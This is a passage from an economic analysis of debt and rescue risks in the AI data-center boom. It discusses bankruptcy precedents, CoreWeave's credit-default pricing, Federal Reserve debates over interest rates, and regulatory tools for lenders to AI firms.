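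By contrast, banks arranged about $2 billion of new loans for WorldCom when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its network kept carrying phone calls and internet traffic. It left bankruptcy in 2004 with a new name and much less debt, and Verizon later bought it. Federal agencies were among its customers, but the government had so little fear of losing service that in 2003 it temporarily barred WorldCom from new federal contracts because of its accounting fraud.

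A data center could go through bankruptcy in much the same way, because a new owner can run it with the same chips and power supply. A developer is harder to preserve. Suppose one takes in $40 billion a year and spends $25 billion running its existing models, $30 billion developing new ones and $5 billion on interest, so it loses $20 billion a year. In bankruptcy it could stop paying interest and suspend research, which would leave it with $15 billion a year. But unlike WorldCom's cables, its researchers could leave for a rival within weeks, and its customers might follow once the rival had a better model.

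The best precedent for AI depends on the state of the credit markets. If private lenders are willing to finance a bankruptcy, as they were in 2002, the government can leave the company to the courts. If they aren't, as in 2009, the government may have to lend the money itself or let a usable business close. If it lends, it can still let the shareholders lose everything, as it did at GM. The Revolving Door Project's demand for no public funds under any circumstances would rule out even a loan on those terms.

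### What borrowing costs reveal

Investors who expect a rescue should accept a lower interest rate than a company's own risk warrants. Ignoring the extra return that investors want for taking a risk at all, a rough formula is:

extra interest = chance of default × share lost × (1 − chance of rescue)

"Extra interest" means the amount above what the government pays. The yearly price of default insurance is a good substitute for it.

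Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12 percent of the insured debt per year in late November. That price limits the possible combinations of how likely a default is and how likely investors think a rescue is, but we can't work out both from the price alone. The table shows the combinations for lenders who would lose 60 percent of their money.

| Chance of rescue that investors expect | Yearly chance of default needed to explain a 12 percent price |
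|---|---|
| None | 20 percent |
| 25 percent | 27 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 75 percent | 80 percent |

Investors could strongly expect a rescue only if they also thought CoreWeave was almost certain to fail soon. That belief would be hard to reconcile with the more than $10 billion in orders for its December loan, although Meta's contract backed that loan. For comparison, companies rated single-B, well into junk territory, have historically defaulted at about 3 or 4 percent a year. If lenders lost 60 percent on each default, that risk would justify only about 2 percentage points of extra interest a year. Investors may be hoping for a little government help, but they are not lending to CoreWeave as if the government guaranteed its debt.

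The price of insuring Oracle's debt supports the same conclusion. It was four times as high as a year earlier, even though Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI and would benefit if the government rescued OpenAI. Intel is an even better example because the government owns part of it, yet the price of insuring its debt reached a record high on 5 November. Investors evidently don't see the government's purchase of a company's shares as a promise to repay the company's debts.

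Another test is to compare prices before and after an official statement. If lenders had been counting on a rescue, Sacks's denial should have raised the borrowing costs of weak AI companies. Tangermann wrote that the denial had unsettled investors further, but AI shares were already falling that week for other reasons, and a reaction in share prices is weak evidence of what lenders expected.

People most often mention OpenAI as the candidate for rescue, but its partners do much of the borrowing for its data centers. The price of the partners' debt depends on their own financial health as well as OpenAI's, so it is an imperfect substitute for the price of OpenAI's debt.

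The test hardly works for the strongest companies. A Meta bond of about four years pays only 0.41 percentage points more than a comparable Treasury, according to Patterson and Mallaby. If Meta had a one-in-1,000 chance of default each year and lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, even a certain rescue could lower its interest rate by only 0.06 points. Small differences in how easily two bonds trade can matter more than that. Meta's 40-year bond pays 1.4 to 1.8 points extra, but nobody has a reliable estimate of Meta's chance of default over 40 years.

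CoreWeave's bond prices also don't indicate whether the government would rescue its lenders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all its depositors, including those with more than the insured limit, but let its shareholders and bondholders take losses. In an AI bust, it could likewise let CoreWeave go bankrupt and then support a bank or insurer that had lent too much to data centers. CoreWeave's bondholders would get nothing from such a rescue, so expecting one gives them no reason to accept a lower interest rate.

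## What the Federal Reserve can do before a crisis

Governments decide on rescues after loans have gone bad. If Schmid is right that the circle of AI contracts is getting too leveraged, the Fed could act earlier, either by making borrowing more expensive for everyone or by being stricter with particular lenders. Schmid does want higher interest rates, but he gives inflation as the reason, not AI debt.

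### Schmid's case for higher rates

In his prepared text for the Omaha summit, which the Kansas City Fed published, Schmid listed the AI buildout among the causes of inflation, along with oil, tariffs and strong consumer demand. Excluding energy, prices had risen 3.2 percent in 12 months, well above the Fed's 2 percent target. He argued that the Fed should look only at total inflation and not treat it differently when it comes from a few prices rising faster than the rest. Some prices are always rising faster than others, he said, because that is how a market moves resources to where people want them.

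Suppose the goods that AI makes scarce account for 5 percent of consumer spending and their prices rise by 20 percent, while all other prices rise by 2 percent. Total inflation is then 2.9 percent. Schmid would respond as he would if every price had risen by 2.9 percent. If the Fed made an exception for AI, it would leave out those goods, count inflation as 2 percent, and not respond.

The Fed's inflation target covers only what consumers buy, so the price of concrete for a data center doesn't count directly. The AI buildout affects the target once it raises the prices households pay. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed reports in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that this has started to happen with memory chips, whose higher prices are reaching consumer electronics.

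Textbooks advise central banks to "look through", or ignore, inflation from a temporary loss of supply, because higher rates can't produce more oil and may take effect only after the shortage has ended. In a July speech, also published by the Kansas City Fed (2026), Schmid said he largely disagreed. He argued that strong demand is almost always part of the problem and that how long inflation lasts depends on how the Fed reacts. The textbook advice doesn't fit AI well anyway, because the buildout adds demand for chips and construction workers without removing any supply.

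Mary Daly has moved closer to his view. In June she did not think AI was behind the rise in inflation, according to Saphir (2026) in *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation*. By October, Brown and Irwin (2026) reported in *SF Fed president*, she was warning that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up, which could keep inflation going for longer than the Fed would normally ignore.

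Schmid got some of what he wanted six weeks after Omaha, when the rate-setting committee voted 12–0 on 16 September to raise rates (Federal Reserve, 2026). It was the first increase in three years (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). In October the committee voted 10–2 to keep its benchmark rate at 3.75 to 4 percent (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Both dissenters wanted to raise it another quarter point. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said most of his colleagues did not think the economy was too strong (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). The rate was unchanged in early December.

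The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that many members signaled support for more rate increases after inflation sped up again in October. November's weak jobs report has since given the others a reason to wait.

### How higher rates would affect AI borrowers

Suppose a new data center would cost $1 billion, all of it borrowed, and earn $90 million a year after running costs. At 8 percent interest it would make $10 million a year, so the builder goes ahead. At 9.5 percent it would lose $5 million a year, so the builder drops the plan, and there is one less loan that could go bad. But the owner of an identical, finished data center whose loan comes due this year has to refinance at 9.5 percent and starts losing money.

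Higher rates would therefore hold down total AI debt but make some of the existing debt riskier. The harm may also come first, because a borrower who has to refinance in the spring pays the higher rate from then on, while it could take years for fewer new projects to make much difference to total debt.

The effect would also be very uneven. Alphabet can pay for much of its building from its own cash, and the interest on Meta's Hyperion bonds won't change before 2049. CoreWeave is more exposed because the interest on its $4.35 billion December loan moves with a benchmark rate. If that benchmark follows the Fed's rate, a quarter-point increase would cost CoreWeave about $11 million a year. Nervous investors pushed the yield on its bonds up by 5 percentage points between July and October, as much as 20 quarter-point increases.

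The Fed has less control over long-term rates, which matter more for a 20-year project. Treasury yields rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), market commentators thought heavy borrowing for AI was one of the causes, because it competes with government borrowing for investors' money. Patterson and Mallaby note that the yield on 30-year Treasuries recently reached 5.31 percent, the highest since 2007. So the AI buildout may already be raising borrowing costs for itself and for homebuyers.

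Sweden's experience is a warning against using interest rates mainly to control debt. Its central bank raised its main rate from 0.25 percent to 2 percent in 2010 and 2011, partly because households were borrowing so much. Inflation then fell far below target while unemployment stayed high, and by late 2014 the bank had cut the rate to zero. Schmid's position is easier to defend because American inflation is above target, which is a reason to raise rates even if AI debt turns out to be harmless.

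### Stable prices or a stable financial system

In a May 2026 essay, Lenzu explains how AI could bring the Fed's two aims into conflict. Companies that adopt AI must first reorganize, clean up their data and train people, so their costs rise before their productivity does. Meanwhile, investors already expect the gains, so share prices rise, people spend more, and AI companies borrow against revenue they don't have yet. As a result, inflation and debt both build up before AI has raised productivity much.

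If the Fed raises rates to fight the inflation, it could bring down share prices, especially those of companies whose profits are far in the future. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar of profit in 20 years is worth about 38 cents today. At 6 percent it is worth 31 cents, or 17 percent less. A dollar of profit next year loses only about 1 percent of its value. But if the Fed keeps rates low to protect the financial system, inflation gets worse. Lenzu calls this a "centrifugal bind" because the two goals pull the Fed in opposite directions.

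A central bank could wait if it knew that the productivity gains were coming soon, but Lenzu writes that for years an overheating economy can look the same in the data as one that can now grow faster. Even good news about productivity might not justify low rates. If AI permanently makes the economy grow faster, it also permanently raises the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. If the Fed then left its own rate unchanged, it would stimulate the economy more than it intended.

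Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, is more worried about raising rates too much. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes 2026), an August commentary for Fortune, he points out that higher rates reduce investment and innovation as well as spending. If a data center and the businesses around it go to another country, cutting American rates a few years later may not bring them back. The Fed would also never find out how much productivity growth the country had lost, because lost growth, unlike inflation, doesn't show up in the statistics.

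Gomes and Lenzu both cite Alan Greenspan's record as Fed chair in the 1990s. Unemployment had fallen so low that many officials wanted higher interest rates. Greenspan suspected that computers had made the economy more productive, and mostly resisted. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low. Gomes asks how much of that boom the country would have missed if the Fed had kept raising rates. Lenzu agrees that Greenspan was right about productivity, but points out that the dot-com crash came anyway.

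Greenspan could wait because inflation was low. In July 2026 Schmid said inflation had been above the target for five years in a row, which makes it much harder to ask the public for patience. Gomes accepts that persistent inflation needs a response and says he isn't arguing for easy money. His fear of losing the industry to other countries seems exaggerated if rate increases are small. Most AI infrastructure spending is already in the United States, and a quarter-point increase in interest rates is unlikely to decide where a company builds.

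His stronger argument is that the Fed's biggest problem is not knowing enough about who is financing the boom, how much those lenders have borrowed and how losses would spread. If the danger is hidden leverage, a rate increase could cause the failures the Fed is worried about before it knows where they would happen. "Higher interest rates are no substitute for understanding the problem," he writes. He also wants the Fed to pay more attention to credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay because they might default. The jump in CoreWeave's yield, for example, would not have appeared in any report on inflation or jobs.

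### Tools aimed at lenders

The Fed and other regulators can also target the lenders. These tools leave mortgage rates alone, but each reaches only part of the circle.

| Tool | Whom it can reach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision and stress tests | Banks | In regular use |
| Limits on bank lending to funds | Large banks, and through them the funds that borrow from them | General limits exist, but a special one for AI would need a new rule |
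| Better data on private credit | Potentially all large lenders | Partial data, with calls for more |
| Designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council | Large nonbank lenders and insurers | Legally available, but the Treasury secretary would have to agree |

Bank supervision is the Fed's most direct tool. Examiners can ask a bank for its data-center loans, check who the tenants are and tell it to set aside more money for losses. The annual stress test also affects how much capital a large bank needs. Roughly, the Fed estimates how far the bank's capital would fall in an imaginary recession and adds that fall to a minimum of 4.5 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the fall is 3 percentage points, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs at least $75 billion. If the Fed added an AI bust to the imaginary recession and it cost the bank another $5 billion, the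 bank would need at least $80 billion.

In 2025 the Fed ran a separate exercise to test how banks would handle large losses at funds and other nonbank lenders, and concluded that the big banks could cope. The exercise didn't change any bank's capital requirement. Tests like these protect banks from a bust but do little for a pension fund that owns a neocloud's debt.

A Fed rule from 2018 also limits a large bank's exposure to a single borrower, normally to 25 percent of the bank's core capital. The rule counts borrowers together if they depend on each other, such as when one company gets at least half its revenue from another. But a bank has to check for such links only when its exposure to a borrower is more than 5 percent of its capital. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of capital and lends $2 billion to each of 30 special purpose vehicles that all rent to the same AI developer. The loans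 total $60 billion, which is above the $50 billion limit for one borrower, but each loan is well below the $10 billion threshold for a check.

Capital rules also influence how banks lend. If a bank needs capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, it needs $100 million to lend $1 billion directly to an ordinary company. If it lends the same amount to a private-credit fund and gets first claim on a varied pool of the fund's loans, the rules may count only a fifth of the loan, so it needs $20 million. The lower requirement makes some sense because the fund's investors take the first losses, but less if every loan in the pool depends on the same AI developer. Regulators could require more capital in such cases.

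Stricter rules for banks can also push loans to other lenders. In 2013 regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to companies that already had a lot of debt. New York Fed economists later found that the most closely supervised banks cut back and other lenders took over much of the business, then borrowed more from banks themselves. A limit on direct loans to data centers could have the same result unless it also covered loans to the funds that finance them.

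### Could the Fed supervise an AI company?

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a large nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if two-thirds of its members, including the secretary, vote to do so. The Fed can then limit the company's borrowing, make it hold more capital and require it to plan for its own bankruptcy.

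But the company must be predominantly financial. The test is much the same 85 percent test as for a Dodd-Frank wind-down, except that a company can meet it with assets instead of revenue. Congress wrote it with companies like AIG in mind, and it rules out OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta. Nvidia's lease guarantees don't change this, because a guarantee isn't an asset to the company that gives it and may bring in very little revenue. A chipmaker could guarantee $200 billion of leases without getting any nearer to 85 percent.

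A large life insurer or private-credit firm could pass the test. A vehicle that buys chips and leases them out might too, since some kinds of leasing count as finance. But a single vehicle of this kind is unlikely to be important enough to warrant the council's attention.

The council has rarely used this power. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. A judge overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the council had ignored the costs to the company. The council had released the other three by the end of 2018. Scott Bessent, who now chairs the council, has dismissed talk of systemic risk from AI. The council can also recommend stricter standards for a whole activity, such as lending against chips, but the regulators responsible can refuse if they explain why.

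Designation also shows lenders which companies the government considers dangerous to lose, and they may take this as a promise of rescue. The stricter rules are supposed to offset this expectation, but if they are weak, designation could strengthen the implicit guarantee it was meant to control.

### Finding out who lends to whom

Gomes's proposal for better data doesn't require anyone to decide which companies are dangerous. The Fed already collects details of individual business loans from the largest banks. The main gap is in loans that private funds make without a bank. The government has at least some legal power to fill that gap, because the Securities and Exchange Commission collects confidential reports from fund managers and the Treasury's Office of Financial Research can demand information from financial companies.

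Collecting more of the same data might not be enough. Investors can file data-center debt under real estate, infrastructure or structured credit, as Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out, so a regulator who asked only about infrastructure would miss a lot of it. It would be more useful to ask who ultimately pays the rent, who has guaranteed it and when the loan comes due. Regulators could then add up everything that depends on one AI developer. Publishing the totals might also calm investors in a sell-off, because they could see which lenders had little at stake.

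The "dashboard" of what could go wrong that Daly proposed in August would need this kind of information. There is no public sign that the Fed has built it. The Fed's November report on financial stability partly addressed Gomes's complaint by giving figures for the technology companies' commitments and the banks' exposure, though private deals remain hard to count.

### Warsh's task force

Warsh has set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study AI and similar technologies. *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* quotes its remit, which is to explore what these technologies mean for the Fed's "employment and inflation mandates". Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that Warsh's statement left out financial stability. He thinks the Fed should be asking whether data centers will earn enough cash to repay their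 lenders on time, which is a separate question from whether AI works. He warns that if the Fed ignores this question and ends up rescuing private lenders, public anger could destroy what is left of its independence.

In *My Warsh decoder ring*, Ethan Harris objects to the task force's members. He describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Asha Sharma of Microsoft and the Stanford economist Charles Jones as "true believers" who already agree with Warsh that AI will let the economy grow faster without more inflation. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen warned the task force's conference in San Francisco on 16 November that regulation could limit AI's economic benefits.

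Some of the task force's questions are relevant to debt, though. In a speech at Jackson Hole, Warsh asked whether the price of using older AI models would fall to their marginal cost, the cost of answering one more request. At that price, a developer could pay for electricity but would have nothing left to repay the loan it took out to buy chips. Lenders might then lose money even if people used AI more than ever.

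At the November conference Warsh said Fed staff had begun to evaluate scenarios for AI. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that he called them illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, growth stays above its long-run average and almost everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is just as strong but AI replaces enough workers to push up unemployment. In the third, investors lower their expectations after all the spending, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the staff are also planning for attacks on critical infrastructure.

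The third scenario partly answers Judge, since it shows that the Fed's chair is now thinking about an AI bust. But as Rugaber quotes him, Warsh describes falling share prices leading to job losses, and doesn't mention lenders, guarantees, loans that come due, or inflation. If prices were still rising too fast when AI shares fell, the Fed couldn't cut rates as freely as it did in 2001. To test Schmid's worry, the staff would have to add a large tenant that stops paying rent, and then work out who has promised to pay instead.
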